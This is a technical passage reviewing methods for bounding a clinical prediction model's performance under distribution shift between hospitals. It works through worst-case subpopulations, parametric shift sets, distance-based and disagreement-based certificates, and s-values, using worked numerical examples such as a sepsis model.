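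The dual changes in the same way. The tail-average formula now applies separately to each value of F, so the single threshold η becomes a function:

worst-case risk = the minimum over functions η(F) of E[ η(F) + (1/α) (μ(F, M) − η(F))₊ ].

The best η(F) is the (1 − α) quantile of μ among patients with the same F. For younger patients it is 4%, because more than 80% of them are untested. A sixth of younger patients exceed it by 16 points, so the average excess across all younger patients is 2.67 points. Dividing that excess by 0.2 and adding 4% gives 17.3% again. For older patients the quantile is 30%, and no group exceeds it.

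If F contains age in years and several other variables, few patients share the same values, so the evaluator has to estimate η(F) by quantile regression, which predicts a quantile instead of an average. This is harder than estimating a single threshold. To limit the effect of errors in both μ and η, Subbaswamy and colleagues use the correction that Li and colleagues later disputed.

Because F may include the outcome, the method can cover populations between which conditional transportability fails. For example, a shift set that fixes disease status and lets testing vary can include both a hospital that tests only its sickest patients and one that tests nearly everyone.

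### When a shift amounts to a change of policy

The calculation only reweights source patients, so its result can be read as the effect of a new ordering policy only if F contains the right variables. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove this using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If no unrecorded variable affects more than one recorded variable, it is enough for F to contain every recorded variable that the order does not affect. Otherwise, F has to contain the direct causes of the order, any variables linked to the order through unrecorded common causes, and the direct causes of those variables. Informally, F should include whatever clinicians consider when they order the test, if it is also related to the model's errors.

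Otherwise, the method can overstate the error rate, as in the four-group hospital. Suppose that clinicians there test older patients who seem confused, that the model often errs for confused patients, and that it uses neither the test order nor the result. The 30% error rate among older tested patients then comes from their confusion. If another hospital tested all its older patients, the model would err for 15% of them, the average for all older patients at the source. But with only age in F, the method gives 30%, because it assumes that older patients tested at the new hospital are confused as often as those tested at the source.

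Such omissions are common. According to *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026), clinicians often order the tests found in routine health records because of suspicion, symptoms or earlier results, and a prediction model may include none of these.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which test ordering depends on both age and disease. If an evaluator models a change in ordering policy but holds only disease fixed, the shifted population has a different age distribution. Ordering more tests cannot change anyone's age, so no real change in policy would produce this shift, although the evaluator can still calculate a worst case for it.

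### A sepsis model at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried their method on a model for diagnosing sepsis. Their data came from one hospital, Hospital A, and covered 278,947 emergency department encounters, 2.1% of which involved sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and used the rest to train a random forest on 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. They treated demographics and disease status as immutable and test ordering as mutable, and measured performance by accuracy.

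They then compared the estimated worst case with the model's real accuracy at Hospital B, which had 96,574 encounters and belongs to the same network as A. The test-ordering rate was 11% at A and 23% at B. In the worst-case samples from A, the rate rose as α fell, reaching 23% at α = 39%. The model was less accurate at B than at A, and its accuracy at B roughly equalled the worst case estimated at α = 39%, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

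This result is encouraging because the bound held and was not needlessly pessimistic, but one comparison between two hospitals in the same network cannot show how often the bound would hold elsewhere. Matching the overall ordering rate also does not guarantee that B is in the shift set. At α = 39%, the ordering rate for any kind of patient can rise to at most 2.6 times its source value. If B tested some kinds of patients four times as often as A, it would be outside the set even though its overall rate was only 23%.

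The variables assumed to be immutable also differed. Sepsis prevalence was 2.1% at A and 2.8% at B. A rule that never predicts sepsis would therefore be 97.9% accurate at A and 97.2% accurate at B, a drop of 0.7 points unrelated to test ordering. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from a doubled ordering rate as small, so a difference of this size could matter. If the model missed many sepsis cases, the higher prevalence may explain part of its lower accuracy at B.

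Accuracy is a poor measure for a disease this rare. Disease status was immutable, so sepsis had the same 2.1% prevalence in every worst-case sample. A rule that never predicts sepsis would therefore be 97.9% accurate at every α and would look perfectly robust.

This weakens the comparison with qSOFA, a simple bedside score for detecting patients who may be deteriorating. Subbaswamy and colleagues applied qSOFA to the samples on which their model did worst. The model was significantly more accurate at every share, and they concluded that the model was safe relative to the standard of care under a variety of ordering patterns. But at a prevalence of 2.1%, false alarms can outweigh missed cases in the accuracy figure, so the comparison does not show which method found more patients with sepsis. It would have been more useful to repeat the analysis with a larger loss for a missed case than for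 a false alarm. That would also have required more data, because only about 210 of the 10,000 held-out patients would have had sepsis, and only about 21 of them would be in a 10% sample.

They also compared the model with one designed to be stable when test ordering changes. To train the stable model, they weighted each patient by the inverse of the probability of that patient's test order, given disease status and demographics. In the weighted data, orders are approximately independent of disease, so the model cannot learn to use an order as a sign of sepsis. They then tested each model on its own worst-case samples. The stable model's advantage grew as α fell and became statistically significant at α of 10% or less, as would be expected if the ordinary model relied on clinicians' orders.

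The worst-case samples support this explanation. As α fell, clinicians had tested a larger share of the patients in the sample, and the correlation between sepsis and testing weakened. The ordinary model would therefore do worse at a hospital that tests widely than at one that tests selectively.

### When healthy patients get all the tests

Thams and colleagues object that this weakening can be far too great. In their simple model of a hospital, half the patients are sick, and clinicians test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. A classifier predicts who is sick from whether a test was ordered and what the result was, and is right for 75% of patients. Disease status is treated as immutable and testing as mutable. For any α below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

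With α = 20%, the evaluator must select 20% of the healthy patients and 20% of the sick ones. Clinicians tested 27% of the healthy patients and left 27% of the sick ones untested, so the selection can consist entirely of tested healthy patients and untested sick ones. The classifier has learned that untested patients are usually healthy, so it misses every sick patient in the selection. It also classifies most of the healthy patients as sick because they were tested. Its accuracy falls to 16%, but no hospital would test patients in this pattern.

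Larger shares have a similar problem. At α = 39%, the share in the sepsis comparison, 69% of healthy patients and 31% of sick ones are tested in this simple model's worst case, which almost exactly reverses the original policy. In the sepsis data, the same share only doubled the overall ordering rate. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the testing rates it allows.

The bound is still mathematically correct, but α sets one limit for everyone, so it cannot incorporate the knowledge that sick patients will remain more likely than healthy ones to get tests.

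### Shifting the log-odds of a practice

The alternative that Thams and colleagues propose is to describe the change in practice directly, using a few parameters. The odds of testing are the probability that a patient gets the test divided by the probability that the patient does not. Write θ(F) for the logarithm of these odds at the source. At the target, the log-odds are

θ(F) + s(F; δ),

where s is a *shift function* that the evaluator chooses, and s = 0 when δ = 0. With s = δ, the odds of testing are e^δ times as high for every patient. If Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, then s = δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y lets the two groups' testing change separately. The source log-odds θ can depend on F in any way.

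The source distribution of a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a test is ordered, can take any form, but a continuous variable has to follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. Several mechanisms can shift together, such as the age distribution and the ordering of tests.

The density ratio says how many times as common each kind of patient becomes. If M is 1 for tested patients and 0 for untested ones, it is

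w = e^(s(F; δ) M) × (1 + e^θ(F)) / (1 + e^(θ(F) + s(F; δ))).

Suppose the odds of testing double in both age bands of the four-group hospital, so δ = ln 2, or about 0.69. The tested share rises from 17% to 29% of younger patients and from 25% to 40% of older ones. Younger patients get a weight of 1.71 if tested and 0.86 if not, and older patients get 1.6 and 0.8. The weighted average error is 12.3%.

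Reweighting gives the risk for one value of δ, but the evaluator needs the worst value. Some shifts produce very large weights, which make the estimate depend on a handful of patients. The risk may also have several peaks as δ varies, and a search can stop at the wrong one. Thams and colleagues therefore replace the risk with a second-order approximation around the source. For a single parameter it is

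risk(δ) ≈ risk(0) + δG + ½δ²H,

where G is the gradient, or slope, of the risk at δ = 0 and H is the Hessian, or curvature. When s = δ, both are average covariances at the source:

G = E[cov(ℓ, M | F)] and H = E[cov(ℓ, (M − p(F))² | F)].

Here ℓ is the loss and p(F) is the probability that a patient with a given F is tested at the source. If tested patients have higher losses than untested patients with the same F, G is positive and more testing raises the risk. For a yes-or-no variable, the first covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in error rate between tested and untested patients. The second equals the first times (1 − 2p).

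Younger patients in the four-group hospital have a difference of 16 points and p = 1/6, so their covariances are 2.22 and 1.48. Older patients have a difference of 20 points and p = 1/4, so theirs are 3.75 and 1.88. Averaging over the age bands gives G = 2.83 and H = 1.64. The approximate risk is therefore 10 + 0.693 × 2.83 + ½ × 0.480 × 1.64, or 12.36%, compared with the exact answer of 12.34%.

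With real records, the evaluator trains one model to predict the loss from F and another to predict M from F, then estimates the covariances from their residuals. This method needs no density ratios, but its approximation error can grow quickly with the size of the shift. If the odds of testing rise a hundredfold, the approximation gives an error rate of 40%, although the true rate could not exceed 24% even if the hospital tested everyone. Thams and colleagues prove that, for this kind of shift, the approximation error is at most ½δ² times the largest change in H between the source and the shifted distribution.

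With several parameters, they limit the overall size of the shift to λ by requiring

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ λ.

The possible shifts then form a ball around the source. Fast algorithms can maximize a quadratic function over a ball even if the function curves upward in some directions. For example, suppose each age band has its own parameter and λ = 0.98. This limit is just large enough for the odds of testing to double in both bands, or to rise by a factor of 2.7 in one band if they stay the same in the other. The worst shift multiplies the odds by 1.97 for younger patients and 2.03 for older ones, and the approximate error is again 12.4%.

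In this example, the older method gives nearly the same answer. The doubled-odds shift also belongs to the conditional subpopulation set at α = 58%, where the worst-case error is 12.6%. The results are close because more testing increases errors in both age bands. They differ much more when the worst case increases testing in one group and reduces it in another.

Thams and colleagues show how an evaluator might rule out such cases with the help of clinicians, using the earlier example of a simple hospital where the classifier is 75% accurate. With no limit on the parameters, the worst case is a hospital that tests all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, where accuracy is 16%. If the changes in the log-odds of testing for sick and healthy patients can differ by no more than 1, the worst accuracy rises to 50%, but this occurs at a hospital that tests nobody. Finally, they apply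 the same change in log-odds to all patients and let the overall testing rate fall by at most 20 percentage points. The worst accuracy is then 69%, at a hospital that tests 30% of its patients.

A worst case of 69% is much more informative than one of 16%, and a clinician can judge whether a hospital might test so few patients. But every revision made the classifier look better, and no data from another hospital supported any of them. An evaluator who keeps removing unwelcome worst cases will eventually get a reassuring answer, so it would be safer to agree on the limits before looking at the results.

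### An experiment with generated faces

In their main experiment, Thams and colleagues used images of faces rather than medical records. A neural network predicted gender from the images, and the researchers asked how its accuracy would change if attributes such as baldness, lipstick and glasses became more or less common in different groups. They generated the faces with a second neural network, so they could produce new images under any shift and measure the first network's true accuracy.

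Eight attributes could shift, with 31 parameters in total and λ = 2. A shift of that size, spread evenly across the parameters, would multiply or divide each set of odds by about 1.4. The search was repeated 100 times, each time with 1,000 new validation images. The classifier's accuracy fell from 0.912 to an average of 0.874 under the shifts found by the second-order approximation. In one typical shift, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. Accuracy was lower under this shift than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

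For comparison, they also searched for the worst shift by importance sampling, which reweights the images for each candidate shift. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for importance sampling. Accuracy under the shifts found by importance sampling averaged 0.889, but the method had estimated 0.821. This is probably because the search tends to select shifts for which a few heavily weighted images happen to make accuracy look low, and estimating the effect from the same images then exaggerates the damage.

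Larger shifts reduced accuracy further but made the approximation less reliable. The table gives averages for the shifts that the approximation found.

| Limit λ | True accuracy | Estimate from the approximation | Estimate from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| 6 | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.715 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.466 | 0.625 |

These results favour using the approximation to find a shift and reweighting to estimate its effect, but that shift may not be the worst one. At λ = 10, importance sampling found shifts with an average accuracy of 0.596, so the true worst case was below the 0.648 in the table. The estimate therefore describes performance under the most damaging shift that a particular search could find, and is not a guaranteed bound.

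### What a parametric set leaves out

The face experiment favoured the method because the researchers knew every mechanism that generated the attributes. A hospital's evaluator would have to record the practice that might change and whatever influences it, and estimate how they are related. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change how common an attribute is but not how images with given attributes look. In a hospital, the method therefore couldn't represent a new scanner that changes the appearance of every image if nobody had recorded a variable describing the difference. Conditional subpopulations have the same limitation, because they also consist of reweighted source patients.

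If an evaluator omits a shift, the reported worst-case error can be far too low. Suppose an evaluator allows the odds of testing to double in the four-group hospital and reports a worst-case error of 12.4%. At the target, the odds do double, but the model also errs for 50% of older tested patients instead of 30%. The real error rate is then 15.5%, and people might not have checked because the reported worst case was low.

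More flexible sets of causal models may reduce this problem without removing it. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses a class of such models as its shift set when evaluating rules that choose an action for each case, but someone still has to decide which models belong in the class.

Another approach is to train a model to be robust to changes in how clinicians observe patients. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) does this by modelling the observation process along with survival. The paper criticises earlier training methods for assuming specific shifts or requiring samples from the target population. It also cites a study in which several state-of-the-art methods failed to improve predictions of in-hospital death across the eICU hospitals.

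### Testing particular changes in practice

Some recent medical studies examine specific changes but do not search for the worst one. AFISP, a tool that Subbaswamy and colleagues published in 2024, searches for a worst case but lets the mix of all 91 attributes change, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single practice.

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients at one institution, with and without features that describe when and how often staff measured each patient. In later patients from the same institution, the features reduced log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most, by 0.0056. Among 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, they raised it by 0.0011 (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to 0.0036), so they gave no clear benefit there. Measurement practice therefore seems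 to be a source of shift between hospitals.

The features did help when Pike trained models on the multi-hospital data and tested them at the single institution. He suggests that such features may transfer better if the training data cover a wide enough range of measurement practices.

He also simulated changes in practice by deleting measurements from the records of patients at the other hospitals. In one test, deleting the last 12 hours of measurements gave a higher log loss than deleting the same number at random. The difference was 0.032 for the model with measurement-pattern features, but only 0.007 for the model without them. Both versions of the records contain the same patients with the same outcomes, so the unrecorded reasons for testing cannot change the patient mix as they did in the example of the confused patients. But deletion can only show the effect of measuring less, since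 nobody knows what an extra test would have found.

*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) reweighted recordings of electrical activity in the brain and heart to reverse the association between how staff had recorded a signal and the patient's diagnosis, while keeping the mix of diagnoses and the mix of recording conditions fixed. In the brain recordings, where the researchers had created the association themselves, reversing it lowered the AUROC of a classifier trained with the association by 0.20 to 0.22. A control classifier trained without the association was unaffected. The reversal is used to detect whether a classifier relies on the recording conditions. The researchers do not present it as a forecast for another hospital, and a complete reversal may be as unrealistic as testing only healthy patients.

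Once a target hospital has its own outcome data, an evaluator can check whether the choice of mutable variables was right. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method that compares source and target data. It first tests whether performance has become unacceptably worse in any sufficiently large subgroup. If so, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could account for the decline. SHIFT reports every explanation that the tests do not reject, so with a small sample the list may include many variables unrelated to the decline.

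## Distances between distributions and the smallest shift that makes a model fail

An evaluator who cannot list every variable that may shift can instead choose a measure of distance and a radius. The shift set then contains every target distribution within that radius of the source.

### Four measures of distance

Write p for the share of one kind of patient at the source and q for its share at the target. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the target from the source is

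KL = the sum over all kinds of patient of q log(q/p).

The KL divergence is 0 if the two populations are the same. It is infinite if the new population includes a kind of patient never seen at the source (p = 0), so a set with any finite KL radius excludes hospitals that treat such patients.

The *Hellinger distance* is

H = √(1 − the sum of √(pq)).

It runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with no kind of patient in common. New kinds of patient increase it but do not make it infinite.

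The *Wasserstein distance* depends on how the evaluator chooses to measure the difference between two patients, for example by counting the attributes on which they differ. The distance between two populations is the smallest average change per patient that turns one into the other. The new population can include patients never seen at the source, and these patients add little to the distance if they closely resemble source patients.

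The subpopulation set with share α also fits this description. It limits the density ratio q/p to at most 1/α for every kind of patient. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio over the target's patients, so every hospital in the set has a divergence of at most log(1/α). But the ratio can be large even when the divergence is small. If a condition rises from 0.1% of patients to 1%, the ratio for patients with the condition is 10, while the divergence is only 0.014.

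The table shows all four measures for the four-group hospital. The Wasserstein distance counts a change in age band or in testing as one unit.

| Target | KL | Hellinger | Wasserstein | Largest density ratio | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older target | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2 | 13.2% |
| Younger target | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 7.8% |
| Younger untested patients only | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 2 | 4% |
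| Source mix plus 10% children | Infinite | 0.23 | Depends on how children compare with adults | Infinite | 9% to 19% |

The older and younger targets are equally far from the source by KL and Hellinger distance, but the error rate rises at one and falls at the other. Of the first three hospitals, the one with the lowest known error rate is the furthest from the source. None of these distances depends on where the model makes its errors, so a bound based on distance has to assume the shift goes in the most damaging direction.

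### A certificate from the mean and variance of the loss

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive such a bound for the Hellinger distance. It needs only four numbers: the average loss m at the source, the variance v of the loss, the largest possible loss M, and the radius ρ. With k = ρ²(2 − ρ²), the average loss at any target within the radius is at most

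m + 2(1 − ρ²)√(kv) + k[M − m − v/(M − m)],

provided that ρ is not too large. The proof treats the square roots of the two distributions as vectors of length 1, whose inner product is 1 − H². If the vectors are close together, the average loss under one limits the average loss under the other.

The evaluator does not need to know how the model works, but the loss must have a maximum. The error rate and the Brier score qualify, but log loss does not, because its penalty for a confident wrong prediction has no limit. At a radius of 0, the bound equals the source average. Weber and colleagues also give a version for finite samples and a variant for the AUROC.

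For an error rate e, M is 1 and v is e(1 − e). The error rate at the four-group hospital is 10%, and the older target is at a distance of 0.158, so the bound is 26.9%. The true error rate in the older target is 13.2%.

The bound is tight in this case, because a target at that distance has an error rate of 26.9% if misclassified patients become 2.7 times as common and everything else stays in proportion. It is too pessimistic when such a target isn't a realistic possibility. If only the mix of the four groups can change, an evaluator can apply the same theorem to the groups' error rates instead of individual errors. Their mean is also 10%, but their variance is only 0.0068 and their maximum is 30%, so the bound falls to 14.4%. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate is more conservative than necessary when only one kind of shift is possible.

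Their experiments used 100,000 random mixes of classes for an image dataset and a dataset of reviews. The bound held but was clearly above the observed losses. It was much tighter for a classifier of coloured digits that was perfect on its source data and failed when the colours were swapped. In the extreme case, where a classifier is never wrong on source cases and always wrong on new ones, the bound equals the true error rate. If new cases make up 10% of the target, both are 10%.

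Setting the radius remains the main difficulty. If only the covariates shift, the radius can in principle be estimated from unlabelled target records, but Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data as largely an open problem. An evaluator without target records has to choose the radius by judgement, and few clinicians would know whether 0.16 is a large Hellinger distance. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of distance-based sets in general, and say researchers choose these sets for mathematical convenience.

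### Letting patients' records change

A Wasserstein set has a more concrete interpretation, because the evaluator decides what counts as a small change in a patient. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, study the worst-case average over such a set. For a radius r it is

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E[ the largest value of f(z) − λc(x, z) over all possible patients z ] },

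where f(z) is the loss for patient z and c(x, z) is the cost of changing patient x into z. The number λ acts as a price. Each source patient changes into whichever patient has the highest loss after paying for the change, and the best λ makes the average change fit the radius.

In the four-group hospital, testing older untested patients adds the most expected error per unit of distance, 20 percentage points. These patients make up 30% of the source, so r = 0.3, the distance of the older target, is just enough to test all of them, and the worst-case error is 16%. Such a hospital is easy to imagine, although the calculation assumes that newly tested patients acquire the error rate of those already tested.

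When records contain dozens of laboratory values, the evaluator must decide how a change in creatinine compares with ten years of age, and the bound depends on that decision. Many Wasserstein certificates also need a limit on how quickly the loss can change as the record changes, and for a large neural network that limit is hard to calculate or too high to be useful. Weber and colleagues compared their certificate with two of this type on simulated data, where they knew the size of the same shift in both their own distance and the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks grew, while theirs hardly changed.

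### Adding a discrepancy to the source error

Unlabelled records from the target make it possible to measure a shift instead of assuming its size. The classical bounds have the form

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy in covariates + difference in labelling.

The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all rules in a chosen class, between the share of source patients and the share of target patients that a rule picks out. The last term is the average difference between the outcome probabilities of similar patients at the two hospitals. Nobody can estimate it without target outcomes, so in practice an evaluator has to assume that it is small, which is a form of conditional transportability.

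The bound is usually loose even if the last term is 0. For the older target, the rule with the largest difference selects younger untested patients, who are 50% of the source and 30% of the target. The discrepancy is therefore 20 points and the bound is 30%, more than twice the true error. The bound is even looser with real records, because a rule that can use every field can often identify which hospital a record came from. If the target's laboratory reports one result in a format the source never used, the discrepancy is 100 points and the bound exceeds 100%, even if the format has no effect on the model's errors.

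Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, also note that the labelling term is undefined if the target has kinds of patient that the source lacks, because the source has no outcome probability for them. They instead match each target patient with nearby source patients, using a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance, and compare outcomes between the matched patients. An evaluator can estimate the resulting bound, but only with labelled data from both hospitals, so it can help explain a loss of performance only after the outcomes arrive.

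### Training a critic to disagree

A bound that covers every classifier in a class is wasteful when the evaluator cares about only one. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep the model fixed and look for a single alternative set of labels under which it would do badly at the target. Their method is called Dis². It trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the model on source patients and disagree with it on target patients. The bound is

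target error ≤ source error + (disagreement at target − disagreement at source) + sampling term.

Suppose a model has a source error of 10%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 5% of source patients and 20% of target patients. The bound is 25% before the sampling term. At a permitted failure rate of 1%, that term adds 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 patients in each sample and 10.7 points with 1,000.

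If the true outcomes replaced the critic, the first two parts of the bound would equal the target error exactly. Those outcomes are unknown at the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's disagreement with the model increases at least as much from source to target as the true outcomes' disagreement with it does. They argue that this is reasonable because the critic was trained to defeat the model, while nobody chose the true outcomes for that purpose. They also cite evidence that simple functions of a neural network's internal features can remain accurate after large shifts.

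This argument is plausible for photographs, where a dog keeps the same label when the style of picture changes, but it is weaker for hospitals. The basic setup assumes that one rule determines the outcome from the covariates at both places, which is a stronger assumption than conditional transportability. The critic is also limited to the recorded data, so if the target's patients wait longer before seeking help and nobody records the delay, no critic can represent its effect on their outcomes.

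Unlabelled data also cannot show whether Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption holds. They note that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself, so the case for the method depends on how often the bound has held.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, one of which was medical. The critic used either all the features in the last layers of the network or only its scores for each class. With all the features, the bound held for every shift but was 28 percentage points from the true error on average. With the class scores, it held for 98.9% of shifts, and the average gap was 15 points. These results exclude models trained to make source and target records look alike, for which the bound based on class scores held only 75% of the time. They expected this because a critic that disagrees with the model mainly on target records can also tell the two populations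 apart. Training that hides the difference therefore limits how much the critic can disagree there, which lowers the bound whether or not the model has improved.

### Less disagreement where the hospitals overlap

The critic is trained to agree with the model on source patients and disagree with it on target patients, and these aims conflict when the same kinds of patient occur at both hospitals. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that this conflict makes training unstable and the critic too pessimistic. Their method trains another classifier to tell source records from target records, then weights each target record by its estimated probability of coming from the target. Disagreement on patients who could have come from either hospital therefore counts less in the critic's training.

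ODD needs the extra assumption that, where the two populations overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to the target error than to the source error. This fails in the four-group hospital, even though only the mix of patients changes and the outcome probabilities stay the same. All four groups occur at both the source and the older target, so the overlap includes everyone, and the error there rises from 10% at the source to 13.2% at the target. The graded weights soften the effect in practice, because older tested patients are twice as common at the target and keep a weight of two-thirds, but the proof still relies on the assumption.

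Mishra and Liu repeated most of the earlier image experiments and added a dataset of online comments. The table gives their results for models not trained to make the populations look alike. ATC, one of the comparison methods, estimates accuracy from the model's confidence and is not meant to be a bound.

| Method | Average gap from true error | Shifts where the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|
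| Dis², all features | 28.4 points | 100% |
| ODD, all features | 25.4 points | 98.9% |
| Dis², class scores | 15.3 points | 98.9% |
| ODD, class scores | 11.9 points | 93.4% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 28.6% |

ODD gives tighter bounds than Dis², partly because some of its bounds are too low. Both methods allowed a failure rate of 1%, but with class scores, Dis² failed for about 1% of shifts and ODD for almost 7%. With either method, the gap between the bound and the true error is also large for a clinical decision. A hospital whose true error rate was 13% might get a bound of 25% from ODD or 28% from Dis², and would probably reject the model either way. None of these experiments used hospital records with a rare outcome.

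The critic may also be too weak. Disagreement changes in jumps, which makes it hard to maximise directly, so both methods train the critic on a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that these substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic, the best solution to the smooth problem may not have the largest disagreement. The bound can then look tight because the search missed a critic that disagrees more. Their own substitute is consistent, and found a larger disagreement than the existing ones in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. This makes the search more reliable, but the model's true performance could still be worse than any critic of the chosen kind would indicate.

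### The least shift that reaches a limit

All these bounds start with a shift and calculate how much worse the model could perform. A hospital may find it easier to start with an unacceptable error rate and calculate the smallest shift that could cause it, since clinicians can often name such an error rate but not an unacceptable divergence. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classes this kind of stability among the properties that evaluators can study without any target data.

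Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, developed one such measure for statistical findings in general. They look for the nearest distribution at which an estimate, such as a regression coefficient, becomes 0. If its divergence from the source is KL, then

s = exp(−KL).

An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift would overturn the finding, and a value near 0 means only a very large one would. To apply this to a model, an evaluator can use the average loss minus the acceptable limit as the estimate.

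Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the loss version directly. The *stability* of a model at a limit y is the smallest KL divergence at which its average loss reaches y. If R is the loss, or the conditional risk when only some attributes may shift, then

stability = the maximum over λ of { λy − log E[exp(λR)] }.

Finding the nearest failing distribution again means searching over one number, λ, instead of all distributions. That distribution comes from multiplying the share of each kind of patient by exp(λR) and rescaling the shares to add up to 100%, an operation called an *exponential tilt*.

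For the subpopulation set, Li and colleagues use α*, the smallest share of the population at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable, as a certificate of robustness. A lower α* is better because the model performs acceptably even in small subpopulations.

### The four-group hospital with a limit of 15%

Suppose the hospital will accept an error rate of up to 15%, compared with 10% at the source. The solution has λ of about 5.57, which gives a multiplier of 1.25 for the group with a 4% error rate and 5.32 for the group with a 30% error rate. The table compares the resulting population with the one that determines α*.

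| Group | Error rate | Share at source | Nearest failure by KL | Worst 55% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, untested | 4% | 50% | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| Under 65, tested | 20% | 10% | 15.3% | 18.3% |
| 65 and over, untested | 10% | 30% | 26.4% | 55.0% |
| 65 and over, tested | 30% | 10% | 26.8% | 18.3% |
| **Average error** | | **10%** | **15%** | **15%** |

The first of these populations has a divergence of 0.15, so the s-value is exp(−0.15), or about 0.86. The value of α* is the fraction of the source reached by adding patients, from the highest-error group to the lowest, until the average error falls to 15%. Here that is 54.5%, or about 0.55.

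A hospital can use the divergence to test its own patient mix. If the mix diverges from the source's by less than 0.15 and each group's error rate is unchanged, the model's average error at the hospital is below 15%. The s-value contains the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate α* gives a simpler test. The hospital is within the 15% limit if no group is more than 1/0.545, or 1.83, times as common as at the source.

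The two tests can disagree. The older target passes the first, with a divergence of 0.10, but fails the second because its share of older tested patients has doubled. A hospital where 90% of patients are younger and untested, with the rest in their source proportions, passes the second test but fails the first because its divergence is 0.37. Failing either test means only that the certificate does not apply, and both hospitals are in fact below 15%.

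Passing does not guarantee acceptable performance either if the error rates change within groups. In the earlier case where this happened, the older target's average error was 17.2%, but the divergence calculated from the group shares is still 0.10.

The choice of attributes matters as much as it did for the worst-case subpopulation. If only the age mix can shift, no hospital exceeds 15%, because that is the average for older patients. Other choices give these results:

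| What may shift | KL needed to reach 15% | s-value | α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Age band and testing | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| All covariates and the outcome | 0.012 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The last row has the same weakness as subpopulations picked by outcome, because both measures depend only on the overall error rate and the limit.

### Why a small shift is not necessarily a likely one

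Neither the s-value nor α* gives the probability that a model will fail at a new hospital, because the source sample contains no information about how often hospitals differ by a given amount. An s-value of 0.86 therefore does not mean an 86% chance of failure, and an α* of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of hospitals will be safe. Namkoong and colleagues do connect the s-value to a probability, but it applies to random sampling. If somebody drew 100 patients at random from the source, the chance that their groups' average error rate would be 15% or more is at most 0.86 to the power of 100, or about three in ten million. A hospital's patients are not a random draw from the source. A geriatric hospital, for example, has mostly older patients because of what it is for, and it may well be the next customer.

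Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating an s-value above 0.6 as a warning, based on their own experience, though they say the threshold should depend on the shift expected between settings. The four-group model's s-value is well above 0.6. But setting a stricter limit on the error rate or allowing more attributes to shift always raises the s-value, so a universal threshold makes little sense for prediction models.

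The smallest shift that makes a model fail is more useful for comparing several models at the same limit and with the same covariates allowed to shift. Namkoong and colleagues did this with American survey data from 2015. Their three models predicted whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. Ten of the 396 covariates could shift, including health status and overnight hospital visits. The limit was an error rate of 44%, about three times the average.

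| Model | Test error in 2015 | KL needed to reach 44% | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.38 |

The boosted trees had the lowest error in 2015 and the lowest stability. Their performance fell substantially in data from the following years, up to 2018, while the other two models held up. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, whose distribution changed. The measure identified the fragile model in advance. But it also ranked logistic regression well above the random forest, although those two performed similarly in later years. Namkoong and colleagues therefore caution against using it for fine comparisons.

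Their conditional risks came from a second model. If that model is too smooth, it can make the prediction model look too stable, as in the subpopulation method. A high limit also makes estimation harder because the tilt then puts most of the weight on a few patients. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, for losses with long tails, no estimator can avoid improving more slowly with sample size once the limit is high enough. An error rate doesn't have a long tail, but its estimate can still depend on a few records.

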